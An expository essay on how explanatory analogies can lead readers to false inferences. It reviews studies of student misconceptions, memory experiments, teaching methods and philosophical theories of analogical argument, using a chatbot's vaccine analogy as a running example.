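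The false belief also persists because students don't think about activation, which would have given them another, correct explanation for the failing heart. They had learned about muscle mainly from skeletal muscle, where the level of activation never varies and so doesn't need to be mentioned. Feltovich and colleagues point out that teachers start with skeletal muscle because it is simpler and more familiar. Some researchers also experiment on the kind of heart muscle most like skeletal muscle because it is easier to work with.

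For this reason Spiro and colleagues count both omissions and false transfers as causes of misconception. They don't measure which does more damage, and in this example their effects would be hard to separate.

#### How common are these errors?

Spiro and colleagues call the errors common but give no rates. Their examples came from discussions that were mostly about other things, and the paper describes no comparison group that learned the same material without the analogies. In *Undergraduates' Understanding of Cardiovascular Phenomena*, Michael, Wenderoth and colleagues (2002) surveyed students in 12 courses at eight institutions about 13 misconceptions about the heart and circulation. The share of students who held each misconception ranged from 20% to 81%. These figures show that such misconceptions are widespread, but they don't show how many began with an analogy.

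Some of students' false beliefs surely did not come from analogies. Feltovich and colleagues quote a medical student who reasoned that vomiting loses acid and diarrhoea loses bicarbonate, which neutralises acid, so "it's better to do both of them at the same time". The mistake came from treating acid and base as simple opposites and forgetting that the patient would be losing a great deal of water. Feltovich and colleagues see analogies as one of many ways in which students oversimplify, often with encouragement from teachers and textbooks. A student who had never heard of the plumbing comparison might have oversimplified blood flow in some other way.

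### Experiments with a comparison group

To show that an analogy causes errors, researchers have to compare students who learn with it with students who learn without it. *Instructional Analogies and Conceptual Misrepresentations* (Zook and Di Vesta, 1991) reports such a comparison among 193 third-grade children. Those who learned by analogy drew more incorrect inferences from irrelevant relations and surface features of the analogy's source than those who were unaware of the analogy.

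In *Effects of Instructional and Learner Variables on Children's Analogically Based Misrepresentations* (Zook, 1993), 96 third and sixth graders learned from an analogy and 17 others did not. The children who learned from the analogy consistently misunderstood the target in ways that came from the source. Some used the wrong set of relations, and some gave the target the literal attributes of the source's objects.

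According to Gentner's theory, people avoid that last error. Zook concluded that neither structure-mapping nor the rival goal-based theories can fully explain how young learners decide what to carry over. Predicting what readers will infer may therefore require considering their age.

The reader's verbal ability may matter too. Zook compared presenting analogies with a specific context and with a general one. With the specific context, children of low verbal ability carried over fewer irrelevant relations, but children of high verbal ability carried over more. Zook and Maier (1994), in *Systematic Analysis of Variables That Contribute to the Formation of Analogical Misconceptions*, ran two further experiments with middle-school students. In these, the specific context reduced errors overall, though its effect again depended on verbal ability. Students with high verbal ability also made fewer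 errors, as did girls. These two results suggest that the same presentation can help one reader and mislead another, but it would be unwise to base a rule for writing analogies on them.

Some of the errors were preventable. An analogy's source often contains more than one system of relations, and children may apply the wrong one to the target. Zook and Di Vesta found that children did this less when they had explicit principles for both the target and the competing system. In Zook and Maier's second experiment, students made fewer errors when they worked out an appropriate general pattern for themselves.

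These studies are better evidence that analogies cause false beliefs than the discussions with medical students, because the comparison groups show what children conclude without the analogy. But the participants were schoolchildren, who may be worse than adults at ignoring surface features. The nearest equivalent with older students is Gentner and Gentner's small second experiment, in which the analogy with mice improved some answers.

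### What students gain from analogies

*Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts* (1993) reports experiments in which people read about scientific concepts in a literal version or one with an analogy. They answered questions about basic facts more accurately after the literal version, but questions that required an inference more accurately after the analogy. This trade-off was especially clear among people new to science.

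Analogies improved inferences in these experiments and spoiled them in Zook's, but the results are compatible. An analogy encourages readers to go beyond the text, and whether this raises their scores depends on the questions. With the water analogy, students who reason from reservoirs do well on questions about parallel batteries, while students who see parallel resistors only as two obstacles do badly on questions about those. A test that asked only about batteries would show a benefit without revealing the false belief about resistors.

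The loss of factual knowledge seems avoidable. In *Learning with Analogy and Elaborative Interrogation*, McDaniel and Donnelly found that highlighting key words in a text that contained an analogy raised factual learning to about the level achieved with the literal text. Adding schematic pictures had no effect.

Analogies may not help readers who already know something about the subject. Donnelly and McDaniel (2000), in *Analogy with knowledgeable learners*, gave college students familiar concepts. The analogy improved the students' scores when the presentation discouraged them from using what they knew, but lowered their scores when it encouraged them to use that knowledge. The second situation is probably more natural, since people don't usually set aside their knowledge when they read.

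In *When Analogies Harm*, Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues (2018) describe the research on whether analogies improve learning from science texts as mixed. In their first experiment, 83 undergraduates read five texts, either with or without an analogy, and the analogies made no significant difference to comprehension test scores. The scores suggested that the comparison of the atom to the solar system in particular had failed to help.

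Wiley and colleagues dropped the text about the atom from their second experiment. They kept the one that compared the circulation to a city's plumbing, although Spiro and colleagues had linked a very similar comparison to errors among medical students. They also moved the analogies from the beginning of each text into the discussion of the concept, and with the revised materials the analogies did improve comprehension. Their readers were mostly first-year students with little background in the subject, and the text was at high school level, where a reader can do well without thinking about the density of blood.

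Studies of science lessons report much larger benefits. A Turkish thesis, *Fen öğretiminde analoji kullanımının akademik başarı ve fen dersine yönelik tutuma etkisi*, combined 54 studies and found that analogies improved achievement by 1.029 standard deviations (Hedges' g). If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of this size means that the average student taught with analogies scored higher than roughly 85% of those taught without them.

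That is a very large effect for a teaching method, and there is some reason to doubt that analogies caused all of it. *Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies in science education* combined 218 studies, with 18,051 students, of three quite different strategies for correcting misconceptions. One of them, cognitive bridging, leads students from something they already understand to something they don't, often by analogy. The overall effect was g = 1.10, almost the same as in the thesis. When such different methods seem to work equally well, part of the effect may come from something the studies have in common, such as comparing a carefully planned lesson with an ordinary one. Teachers' analogies probably still help on average, but an average score can rise while many students acquire the same false belief, because one or two wrong answers hardly affect the total.

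Spiro and colleagues argue that an analogy can help a beginner but later get in the way, because students keep reducing the subject to the part the analogy covered. Richland and Zhao (2026) reach a similar view in a recent review, *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications*. They write that a single, very concrete analogy may help students make sense of something at first but carries a greater risk of misunderstanding than several carefully aligned comparisons.

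Medical students may have believed for several years that a failing heart has simply stretched too far by the time they have to treat a patient with heart failure.

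## Do readers notice the false inferences, and do warnings help?

A false inference would do less harm if readers remembered that it was their own. If an answer compares a vaccine to a poster, for example, a reader might conclude that protection ends. A reader who remembers drawing that conclusion can go back and question it, but one who thinks the answer stated it has little reason to. To find out which is more common, psychologists have given people a text with an analogy and later asked them what was in it.

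### Remembering an inference as part of the text

In *Memory for Analogies and Analogical Inferences*, Blanchette and Dunbar (1999) gave 48 undergraduates a text about either legalising marijuana or spending public money on sports stadiums. For half of them, the text ended with an analogy. The marijuana text compared the situation to the years when alcohol was illegal, and the stadium text compared it to people raising the price of generators during an ice storm. The last paragraph described only the alcohol ban or the generator sales, so readers had to work out what followed for marijuana or stadiums.

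A week later, 44 of the students came back and wrote down everything they could remember from the text. Blanchette and Dunbar had already reworded each statement about the source to fit the target. For example, the text said that banning alcohol had led criminal organisations to take over its production and sale, so the matching inference was that banning marijuana does the same. They then looked for these inferences in what the students wrote.

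| Length of text | Recalled an inference, with the analogy | Recalled an inference, without it | Recalled the analogy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three pages | 9 of 12 (75%) | 3 of 11 (27%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| One paragraph | 4 of 11 (36%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Both | 13 of 23 (57%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 9 of 23 (39%) |

(The paper prints 3 of 12 for the second figure in the first row, but its totals and its test statistic only fit 3 of 11.)

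Some students who never saw the analogy also "recalled" an inference, presumably because it is common knowledge that banned drugs attract criminals. The analogy more than doubled the rate of this false recall. Both groups recalled about the same number of facts, so better memory in general doesn't explain the increase.

The last column may matter more for explanations. After a week, most readers of the long text had forgotten the comparison, but many still had a conclusion that they could have drawn from it. Similarly, when Dunbar went back to interview laboratory scientists about a discovery, they remembered it but often not the analogies that had helped them reach it.

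Blanchette and Dunbar conclude that people absorb inferences into their memory of a text when they have a lot of information about the subject, but not when they have little. The evidence for that contrast is weak. The analogy made a significant difference only for the long text, but with 10 to 12 people in each group, the gap between the two effects could easily be chance. The students also had to list arguments for and against legalisation or stadium funding in the first session, so some may have used the analogy there and, a week later, remembered their own argument.

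Blanchette and Dunbar followed this up in *Representational Change and Analogy* (2002) with four experiments that used a recognition test. They showed people sentences from the text, new sentences, and inferences from the analogy that had not appeared in the text. People who had read the analogy wrongly recognised the inferences as part of the target's description. This happened after different delays, with an unfamiliar subject, and when the source and target had few surface features in common. Reading times suggested that people drew the inferences while reading about the source.

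#### Without noticing, and without agreeing

All these readers knew from the text that they were reading an analogy. Twenty undergraduates at Northwestern University, by contrast, read nine short stories knowing only that they would answer questions about them later. In one story, a rich widow died in suspicious circumstances. Half of the students read that her niece flew in from another city when she heard the news, and the other half read that the niece had been in town and left. In a later story, a rich man died and his nephew took a plane to Rio de Janeiro. The story didn't make clear whether the nephew was going to the funeral or running away.

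After an unrelated task of about 20 minutes, the students had to decide which statements in a list had appeared in the stories. They accepted 72.5% of the statements about the later stories that matched the earlier version they had read, and 25% of those that matched the other version, although none of these statements had appeared. Of the students, 90% had noticed that some stories were alike, but 80% said that every story made complete sense on its own.

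Two further experiments, with twenty students each, make it less likely that the students had simply mixed up the stories or taken an idea from the earlier one. In the first, the earlier story contained both possible ideas, but only one was in the position that corresponded to the gap in the later story. Students accepted that one 58% of the time and the other 31%. In the second, the later story went on to confirm or contradict the inference. Students took 182 milliseconds per syllable to read the sentence when it contradicted the inference, compared with 137 when it agreed. So they seem to have made the inference as they read, before anyone tested their memory.

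People don't always use an earlier story so readily. Gray and Holyoak describe a classic experiment in which students had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. Only about 10% thought of the answer unaided, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Reading about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down many roads raised the figure by about 30 percentage points, and a hint that the story might help raised it by about 30 more. Many students missed the analogy until someone pointed it out, whereas a chatbot that writes "a vaccine is like a wanted poster" gives its readers the analogy directly.

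Readers also seem to misremember an analogy's inferences as part of the text even when they dislike the conclusion or think the analogy is poor. In another experiment, people read a passage about the place of gay people in society, and half of them then read an analogy with the historical persecution of left-handed people. Those who read the analogy were more likely to misremember its inferences as statements from the passage, and their earlier attitudes to gay people made no difference to this. People with more positive attitudes did find the analogy more sound.

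#### Remembering is different from believing

A person can remember that a text claimed something without accepting the claim. None of these experiments asked people to defend an inference, or told them that they had drawn it themselves and let them withdraw it. When Smith and Gentner showed students an absurd conclusion about a tennis ball, the students could see that the analogy implied it and still rate the analogy poorly. Readers might show similar judgement if asked directly whether a vaccine stops working once the body has cleared it.

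Many of the inferences were also reasonable. Illegal markets do attract organised crime, and a guess about why a fictional nephew flew to Rio can't be false. Readers were mistaken about where the information came from. That may not matter much with a political text, because readers expect to disagree with some of it. But people who ask a chatbot how vaccines work usually want to learn from the answer, and if they remember their own inference as part of it, they are likely to trust that inference as much as the rest.

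### How good is the evidence on caveats?

Spiro and colleagues think that even very detailed warnings about an analogy's limits are probably not enough on their own. They write that when teachers or textbooks explain these limits, students over time tend to keep the "analogical core" and lose the rest.

This claim is about what happens to a caveat over time, but the paper contains no study that followed students after they heard one. The claim rests on discussions with medical students, and Spiro and colleagues don't report which caveats the students had heard, how long ago, or how many others had heard the same ones and understood the subject correctly. Even if a caveat prevented half of all errors, researchers talking to students would still meet many who had made errors.

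Some of their examples don't bear on caveats. The students who explained heart failure by overstretched fibres had mostly made that comparison themselves, so no teacher had the chance to qualify it. The plumbing example is better evidence. Most of those students had been taught a complete account of what opposes blood flow, which is much more than a caveat, and still reasoned as if resistance were the only factor. So students can keep relying on an analogy even when the correct information is somewhere in their course, though a caveat right beside the analogy might have worked.

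Despite their remark about the analogical core, Spiro and colleagues think warnings help, though they think the pull of a simple picture is stronger. The first of their two remedies is to pay more attention to how analogies fail, because learners are more likely to avoid a pitfall if someone has told them what it is. They may well be right, but they haven't measured it.

Researchers could easily test whether a caveat helps readers avoid a false inference. They could write a plain explanation as a baseline, a second version that adds an analogy, and a third that adds both the analogy and a caveat. They would then ask readers a question that anyone who drew the false inference would get wrong, once immediately and again a few weeks later. Comparing answers for the second and third versions would show the caveat's effect, and comparing the two dates would show whether that effect fades.

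Zook and Di Vesta came closest to testing whether warnings help. They found that explicit principles reduced third graders' errors, but a set of principles contains more information than most caveats do.

The memory experiments suggest two ways a caveat could fail even with a careful reader. If people draw inferences while reading about the source, a caveat at the end of the explanation has to undo a conclusion instead of preventing it. And if they later forget the comparison but keep the conclusion, they can no longer apply a caveat about the comparison. For example, someone who has forgotten the poster can't use the warning that "the poster analogy doesn't hold for how long protection lasts."

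### Analogies that correct one another

As a second remedy, Spiro and colleagues propose correcting a misleading analogy with another one. They start with the rowing crew that teachers use to explain muscle, list what it gets wrong or leaves out, and choose the next analogy to address one of those problems. Then they do the same with the new analogy.

A muscle fibre contains thick and thin strands lying side by side. Tiny arms on the thick strands grip the thin ones, pull, let go, and grip again further along, while other arms keep the thin strands from slipping back. This draws the thin strands towards the middle of the thick ones, so the fibre gets shorter although neither kind of strand does. How hard the fibre pulls depends on how many arms are pulling.

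| Analogy | What it gets across | What is still wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| A rowing crew | There are many small arms, which move back and forth against resistance | The rowers move in unison, their oars can tangle, and the whole boat travels one way |
| Two crews in one boat, facing each other | The pulling is towards the middle | Oars slip through water, but the arms hold on to something that moves |
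| A turnbuckle, a metal sleeve that draws two rods together when someone turns it | The parts slide inwards without changing length, and there is a limit to how short the whole can get | It has no arms, and it gives little idea of how far a fibre can lengthen |
| A finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around the fingers when they pull apart | A fibre gets thinner as it stretches, and there is a limit to how long it can get | Nothing inside the tube produces force |
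| A galley where someone calls out which rowers are to pull | Only some of the arms work on any one stroke | How the rowers get their energy |

To fill the last gap, Spiro and colleagues suggest looking more closely at a single rower, who has to eat and use up energy like the muscle's chemical machinery.

The second analogy replaces the first, because two crews show everything one crew does, but the turnbuckle can't replace the crews, because it has nothing that corresponds to the arms. Students therefore have to remember several analogies and know which to use for each question. To make this manageable, Spiro and colleagues propose a composite picture, in the mind or on a screen, in which the relevant images stand out and the others fade. A student thinking about a stretched muscle would see the finger trap clearly, with the two crews rowing inside it.

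They had not completed formal tests of the composite picture when they wrote the paper. They report that it worked well in informal use and invite readers to consider how much the drawings have just taught them about muscle. That is weak evidence, because people who have enjoyed a series of vivid comparisons may overestimate what they understood. They also did not test whether a set of analogies leaves students with fewer false beliefs than one analogy and a good caveat.

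Each new analogy can also mislead. A turnbuckle stays tight after the person turning it walks away, so a student could conclude that a muscle needs no energy to hold a heavy bag still, when it uses energy the whole time. The method depends on someone noticing that false inference and addressing it.

Gray and Holyoak cite independent work with adolescents on climate change and complex systems, which suggests that two analogies may lead to better understanding than one if students get enough help comparing them. In that work, students compare the analogies to find what they have in common, whereas in the muscle example each analogy is added because of a fault in the one before. Gray and Holyoak also warn that working through an analogy uses the same limited attention that students need for the subject itself. Five analogies for one muscle fibre could therefore be too many for a beginner.

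Sometimes a second analogy can replace the first. Students often picture a failing heart as a saggy balloon, which implies overstretching. Spiro and colleagues suggest comparing it to a dying car battery instead, which implies a loss of power. People who hear only the battery analogy don't have to unlearn the balloon one.

### What teachers do with an analogy

Several teaching procedures build the caveat into the lesson. The best known is Teaching-With-Analogies, by the education researcher Shawn Glynn, which has six steps:

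1. Introduce the target.
2. Remind students of the source.
3. Identify the relevant features of both.
4. Map the features that correspond.
5. Point out where the analogy breaks down.
6. Draw conclusions about the target.

Some versions put the conclusions before the limits. The order above seems safer because students learn the limits before the teacher asks them to conclude anything, though they may still draw their own conclusions at step two.

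The Focus-Action-Reflection guide, by Treagust, Harrison and Venville, adds work before and after the lesson. In the focus stage, the teacher considers whether the concept is difficult enough to need an analogy, what the students already know about it, and whether they are familiar with the source. In the action stage, the class discusses how the source and target are alike and how they differ. Afterwards the teacher reflects on whether the analogy was clear and useful, and changes it for next time if necessary.

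Gray and Holyoak build on guides of this kind. They advise teachers to explain the source in full, since students may not know it as well as the teacher assumes, and to spell out each correspondence. If a teacher says only that a cell is like a restaurant kitchen, some students won't know which aspects of a kitchen count. They also advise teachers to say which parts of the source are irrelevant and, where possible, to describe the source selectively so that it fits the target better from the start. Selective description is especially useful to writers because they don't need to add caveats about details they leave out.

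They also recommend having students generate inferences themselves, but only when the students have some grasp of the material. People generally remember what they produce better than what they only read. This is a risk for beginners, because a false inference they work out themselves could be as memorable as a true one.

Gray and Holyoak cite a 1990 experiment by Bean and colleagues as an example of good practice. High school students learned about the cell by comparing it to a factory. One group had a picture, a study guide to the main correspondences, and direct instruction in the mapping, which explained, for example, that mitochondria correspond to the power plant because both supply energy. This group did better on a later test than students who had no picture, students who had only the study guide, and students who read a textbook chapter. The result supports explaining the correspondences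 thoroughly. It doesn't show whether caveats help, because the groups did not differ in whether anyone told them where the comparison fails.

#### Bridging analogies

Brown and Clement studied the opposite problem in physics teaching, where students reject an inference that is true. Many students don't believe that a table pushes up on a book lying on it, though they do believe that a spring pushes back against a hand pressing it down. When a teacher says that the table is like the spring, students often reply that tables are rigid and don't push.

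The solution is to put intermediate cases between the two. The teacher asks about a book on a soft foam pad, then about a book on a thin board that bends under it. At each step, students discuss whether the new case is like the last one. By the time they return to the table, they can think of it as a very stiff spring that bends too little to see. Clement later found that high school classes taught this way gained more than classes taught the usual way. The lessons also included discussion and demonstrations, so the gains can't all be credited to the analogies.

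Bridging doesn't directly prevent false inferences, and a chain of persuasive steps could lead students to a wrong conclusion as easily as to a right one. Writers can still adopt the habit of asking, for a particular inference, whether the target behaves like the source in that respect. The wanted poster analogy would fail if anyone asked whether the immune system needs the picture to stay up, as a person reading a poster does.

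### Writing for a reader without a teacher

All these procedures depend on a teacher who can hear what students conclude and correct it. A chatbot could imitate this by asking the reader to predict what happens to protection after a month, but many readers will close the window without answering, so the explanation itself has to prevent most misunderstandings. No experiment has settled how best to write such an explanation, so the following advice is an inference from the evidence on memory and teaching.

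A caveat should come as close as possible to the statement that invites the false inference, and before any conclusion that depends on that inference. By the time readers reach a general disclaimer at the end ("of course, no analogy is perfect"), they have probably drawn their inferences, and the disclaimer doesn't identify which one is false.

A warning should also state the true fact about the target in words that make sense without the analogy. A reader who has forgotten the poster can still use the sentence "Your body keeps cells that recognise the virus after the vaccine itself has gone." The warning should explain what follows from the difference as well as the difference itself, because the medical students knew that blood vessels stretch and still made errors about blood flow.

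Applied to the vaccine example, this might give:

> A vaccine is like showing some guards a picture of a robber. They soon throw the picture away, but they remember the face. Your body responds to the vaccine by making new cells that do the remembering. How long they protect you depends on the disease. Two childhood doses against measles protect you for life, but you need a tetanus booster every ten years.

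Here the first caveat is part of the story about the guards, and the rest are plain statements about vaccines. Moving the picture from a wall into the guards' hands also removes the detail that caused the trouble. But the new version has another weakness, since readers may imagine the guards stopping the robber at the door and conclude that a vaccinated person can't become infected. A writer could add a caveat about that too, but might then need more.

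Sometimes it is better to drop the analogy. One sign is that the false inference concerns what the reader asked about, as it does for an adult asking about boosters. Another is that the caveats are longer than a plain explanation would be. In the example above, the last three sentences answer the adult's question and would do so just as well without the guards.

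## When does an analogy give good reason to believe its conclusion?

Writers have to recognise that an inference is false before they can warn readers about it. Logicians have developed tests that can help, which they designed for people who use an analogy openly as an argument.

### A standard form and its critical questions

Walton (2014), in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, gives what is probably the most widely accepted version of this argument, which comes from a 2008 book by Walton, Reed and Macagno. It goes like this:

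- The source is generally similar to the target.
- A certain claim is true of the source.
- So the claim is true of the target.

Three critical questions accompany the scheme. These are standard questions for finding weak points in an argument of this type:

1. Do the source and target differ in ways that weaken the comparison?
2. Is the claim about the source correct?
3. Does some third case also resemble the source, even though a different conclusion is right for it?

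In 1785, Thomas Reid argued by analogy for life on other planets. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* reports his observations that the planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, rotate and get light from the sun, and that several have moons. He concluded only that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they might have living creatures.

The claim about the source, that the earth has life, is true. But the other planets differ from the earth in important ways. Venus is hot enough to melt lead, Jupiter has no solid surface, and Mars has very thin air and almost no liquid water. The moon travels around the sun with the earth, gets the same sunlight and turns on its axis, but nothing lives there. So those similarities can't be enough for life.

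Nobody in 1785 knew most of this. The philosopher John Stuart Mill later rejected Reid's argument because people were so ignorant about the other planets. In 1933, Susan Stebbing found it "suggestive" because Reid had concluded so little. An inference from an explanation can be much bolder than Reid's. The reader of the wanted-poster analogy concludes that protection does end when the vaccine material clears, not just that it might, and this needs better support than Reid had.

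The critical questions are hard to apply because they don't specify what counts as a good answer. For example, any two things differ somehow, and the question about differences gives no way to tell whether a particular difference seriously weakens the analogy.

Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, objects more broadly. The 2008 book lists 60 main schemes and 44 sub-schemes, which Walton arrived at mainly by collecting and analysing arguments that people often use. Lumer thinks a theory should start from the purpose of arguments, which is to give people justified beliefs, and judges the schemes "neither effective nor truly justified" by that standard. Lumer also points out that in Walton's approach an argument's success depends on what an opponent does. A reader alone with a chatbot has no opponent, though Lumer accepts that readers can use the critical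 questions themselves.

### Why counting similarities fails

Many logic textbooks present an argument from analogy as a comparison of two lists of features. If one thing has a, b, c and z, and another has a, b and c, then the second probably has z too. On this view, more similarities make the argument stronger and more differences make it weaker.

Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they agree in any further one. But the result depends on which properties are listed and how they are counted, as Reid's argument shows. Suppose someone lists four things that Mars shares with the earth: it orbits the sun, has at least one moon, turns on an axis and is subject to gravity. By this rule, four out of four makes life on Mars certain. If a critic adds that Mars is colder, has thinner air and has no oceans, the chance falls to four out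 of seven, or 57%. If the critic then counts the thin air as two differences, low pressure and little oxygen, it falls to 50%.

Mill would not have accepted this calculation, because he required extensive knowledge of both things being compared. But knowing more about them doesn't settle how to divide that knowledge into properties. People who present analogies also choose which similarities to mention, so their lists are not fair samples. Writers of explanations, for good reason, pick the similarities that help the reader understand.

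Some similarities should not count at all. Walton describes a textbook example in which Lucy expects a new Chevrolet to use little fuel because her friend Tom's does. Her argument is stronger if the two cars have the same weight and kind of tyres, but no stronger if they both have tinted windows and vinyl upholstery.

The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a stranger example, with swans as the source and line segments as the target. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans resembles the relation "has the same length as" among line segments. If one swan matches a second in colour and the second matches a third, the first also matches the third, and the same is true of line segments and length. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that gives no reason to expect line segments of the same length to do so.

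A closer resemblance can weaken an argument. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* uses this case to show that systematicity doesn't guarantee a plausible conclusion either.

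### What makes a similarity relevant?

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed an answer in 1966, building on terms from John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities between source and target, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of features of the source that the target may or may not share. In Reid's argument, sunlight belongs to the positive analogy and life to the neutral. Thin air now belongs to the negative analogy.

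Hesse's causal condition is that the feature being carried over must be causally connected, in the source, to the features that both things share. Sunlight meets this condition because plants on earth depend on it, but it is much less clear that life on earth depends on having a moon. Differences matter for the same reason. In a passage quoted in Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction*, Hesse writes that the existence of people on the earth is a weak argument for people on the moon if the ways the moon differs from the earth would tend to prevent people from being there.

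Requiring a causal link between the similarities and the conclusion is much better than counting similarities, but it is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and noise. Pointed metal attracted electricity in the laboratory, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. Franklin knew of no causal link between the twelve similarities and the attraction to points, but his argument was still reasonable. The causal condition also excludes all analogies in mathematics, where there are no causal links.

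Hesse also required that the source and target have no essential difference. But whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion. Unlike a cell, a kitchen can't divide in two. This difference matters if a kitchen analogy is used to explain how cells reproduce, but not if it is used to explain how they make proteins. So an evaluator has to judge each of an analogy's inferences separately, rather than the analogy as a whole.

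#### Bartha's two tests

Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, keeps Hesse's emphasis on connections within the source but allows other kinds of connection besides causes. An analogical argument has to pass two tests:

- **Prior association.** The source has a clear connection between the features it shares with the target and the feature someone wants to carry over. The connection may be a cause, an explanation, a statistical correlation or a mathematical proof.
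- **Potential for generalisation.** Nobody knows of anything that would stop the same connection from holding in the target.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, illustrates them with geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. To see why, call the sides x and y. Since the perimeter is fixed, x + y equals some constant c, and the area is

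```
x × y = x × (c − x)
```

which is largest when x = c/2. Then y is also c/2, and the rectangle is a square.

Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Someone might guess by analogy that of all boxes whose edges have the same total length, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha tests this analogy by checking whether boxes have a counterpart for everything the proof for rectangles uses. The proof uses a fixed sum of the sides, a formula for area and a theorem for finding the largest value. Boxes have a counterpart for each, so the analogy passes, and the guess is also true. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, such as having faces and more corners, but the proof doesn't depend on any of those differences.

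Reid's argument is weak on prior association, because he couldn't have explained how an orbit, a moon and a daily rotation lead to life. It now also fails the other test, because we know that Venus is hot and the air on Mars is thin.

Passing both tests shows only that an argument's conclusion is worth investigating. That helps a scientist choose what to study next, but the reader of an explanation usually wants to know whether the conclusion is true.

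The tests also depend on what the person applying them knows. An immunologist can immediately reject the false inference from the wanted poster. But it may well pass the tests for someone who has never heard of memory cells, because they know of nothing that would keep protection going after the vaccine material clears.

### Facts or general tests?

Norton doubts that any general test can separate good analogical arguments from bad ones. In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists knew that light behaved like a wave. Water waves travel through water and sound waves through air, so they inferred that light must also travel through something, which they called the ether. Hesse's causal condition would not have revealed the mistake, because water and sound waves have a clear causal connection to the medium that carries them. The argument would probably have passed Bartha's tests at the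 time too.

According to Norton, a fact about the two things being compared justifies the inference. He calls this the "fact of analogy". For example, Galileo inferred in 1610 that the moon has mountains. Through his telescope he saw bright points in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and then joined the lit area. Mountain peaks on earth also catch the sun before the plains below them. The fact of analogy here is that straight rays of sunlight produce the patterns of light and dark in both places.

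That fact even allowed Galileo to estimate how high the mountains were. A ray that grazes the moon at the edge of the sunlit area continues in a straight line until it hits a peak. By Pythagoras' theorem,

```
height = √(r² + d²) − r
```

where r is the moon's radius and d is the distance from the edge of the sunlit area to the bright point. Galileo saw some points at more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter from the edge, which is a tenth of its radius. The formula then gives a height of about 0.5% of the radius, or roughly five miles. Galileo's own figure was four.

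Norton argues that the moon's resemblance to the earth matters little to Galileo's argument. Galileo could have used a person turning their head in a room with one lantern, where light reaches the tip of the nose before the rest of it. His argument depends on the fact that sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows on the moon.

Bartha agrees that no universal formula exists and that Norton's account suits Galileo's argument. But he objects that people often discover the fact of analogy last. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared light-emitting atoms to tuning forks, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of hydrogen's light. They had no independent evidence that atoms behaved like tuning forks, because that was what they were trying to find out. The idea failed, but it was reasonable to investigate. Bartha also objects that Norton doesn't help people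 find the relevant fact. Norton (2026) still holds that background facts are what justify such inferences.

The two approaches work quite well together for explanations of well-understood subjects. Under Bartha's tests, an evaluator looks up what makes the claim true in the source and checks whether the target has it too. The answer then comes from facts about the subject, as Norton would expect. Immunologists already know what maintains protection after a vaccination, so nobody has to estimate how similar vaccines are to posters. Explanations of current research are harder to evaluate because the relevant facts may not be known yet.

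### Is an analogy only a way to find a general rule?

Some philosophers think that once people have found the right fact or rule, they no longer need the analogy. The debate began with the philosopher Trudy Govier's distinction between inductive and a priori analogies, which *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts* (Walton and Hyra, 2018) describes. An inductive analogy compares two real cases and draws on observation, as Reid's does. An a priori analogy uses an imaginary case to show how someone should judge a real one.

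The most famous a priori analogy is Judith Jarvis Thomson's. You wake up in hospital connected to a violinist with failing kidneys. Music lovers have kidnapped you because only your blood type can help, and the violinist will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Most people think you may disconnect yourself. Thomson concludes that a woman may likewise end a pregnancy, and the parallel is closest when the pregnancy results from rape. The argument is about treating similar cases consistently, so it doesn't matter that no such violinist exists.

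Explanatory analogies often have imaginary sources too, such as guards who look at a picture of a robber. But readers use them to draw conclusions about facts, such as how long a vaccine protects them. An invented story can make a mechanism easier to understand, but it can't be evidence about how the body works, because the writer chose its details, including how well the guards remember.

The philosopher Bruce Waller argues that Thomson's analogy works by making people notice a principle they already hold, such as that nobody has to keep another person alive unless they have done something to take on that duty. The principle then supports the conclusion without needing the violinist. Liao calls this the eliminative view and describes a legal example from Hendrik Kaptein, in which a court held a steamboat company responsible for money that a passenger lost from his cabin, because innkeepers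 are responsible for their guests' belongings. Kaptein thinks the real reason was a general duty of care for anyone who provides overnight accommodation, and that the resemblance to an inn only helped people think of it.

Govier replies that people often reason from one case to another without accepting any general principle, and that they wouldn't need the analogy if they already accepted one. Liao finds this defence insufficient because people can rely on a principle they haven't put into words. He proposes that an analogical argument combines an argument from a principle with one that weighs several considerations, and that the similarities are a necessary part of it.

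Juthe (2015), in *Analogical Argument Schemes and Complex Argumentation*, also denies that arguments from analogy reduce to a rule. Everything resembles everything else in some way, so nothing follows from similarity alone. Some feature of the source has to "determine" the feature that people carry over. For example, someone might argue that a $40,000 Chevrolet is probably excellent because a $40,000 Porsche is. According to Juthe, this argument assumes a connection between price and quality only for the Porsche, not for cars in general, and the comparison itself justifies extending the connection to the Chevrolet. This is hard to accept completely, since a connection that existed only in one Porsche would give no reason to believe anything about a Chevrolet.

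There is also a middle position, in which people know which factors matter but not what result they produce. Suppose that six things settle what a buyer will pay for a used car:

```
value = f(age, make, mileage, condition, colour, accident history)
```

If two cars match in all six respects, they are worth the same to that buyer. Someone who knows only this rule must know the value of one car to infer the value of the other, so the inference still depends on the analogy. But people rarely know all the relevant factors. Researchers test drugs on animals partly because they can't list everything that might affect the result.

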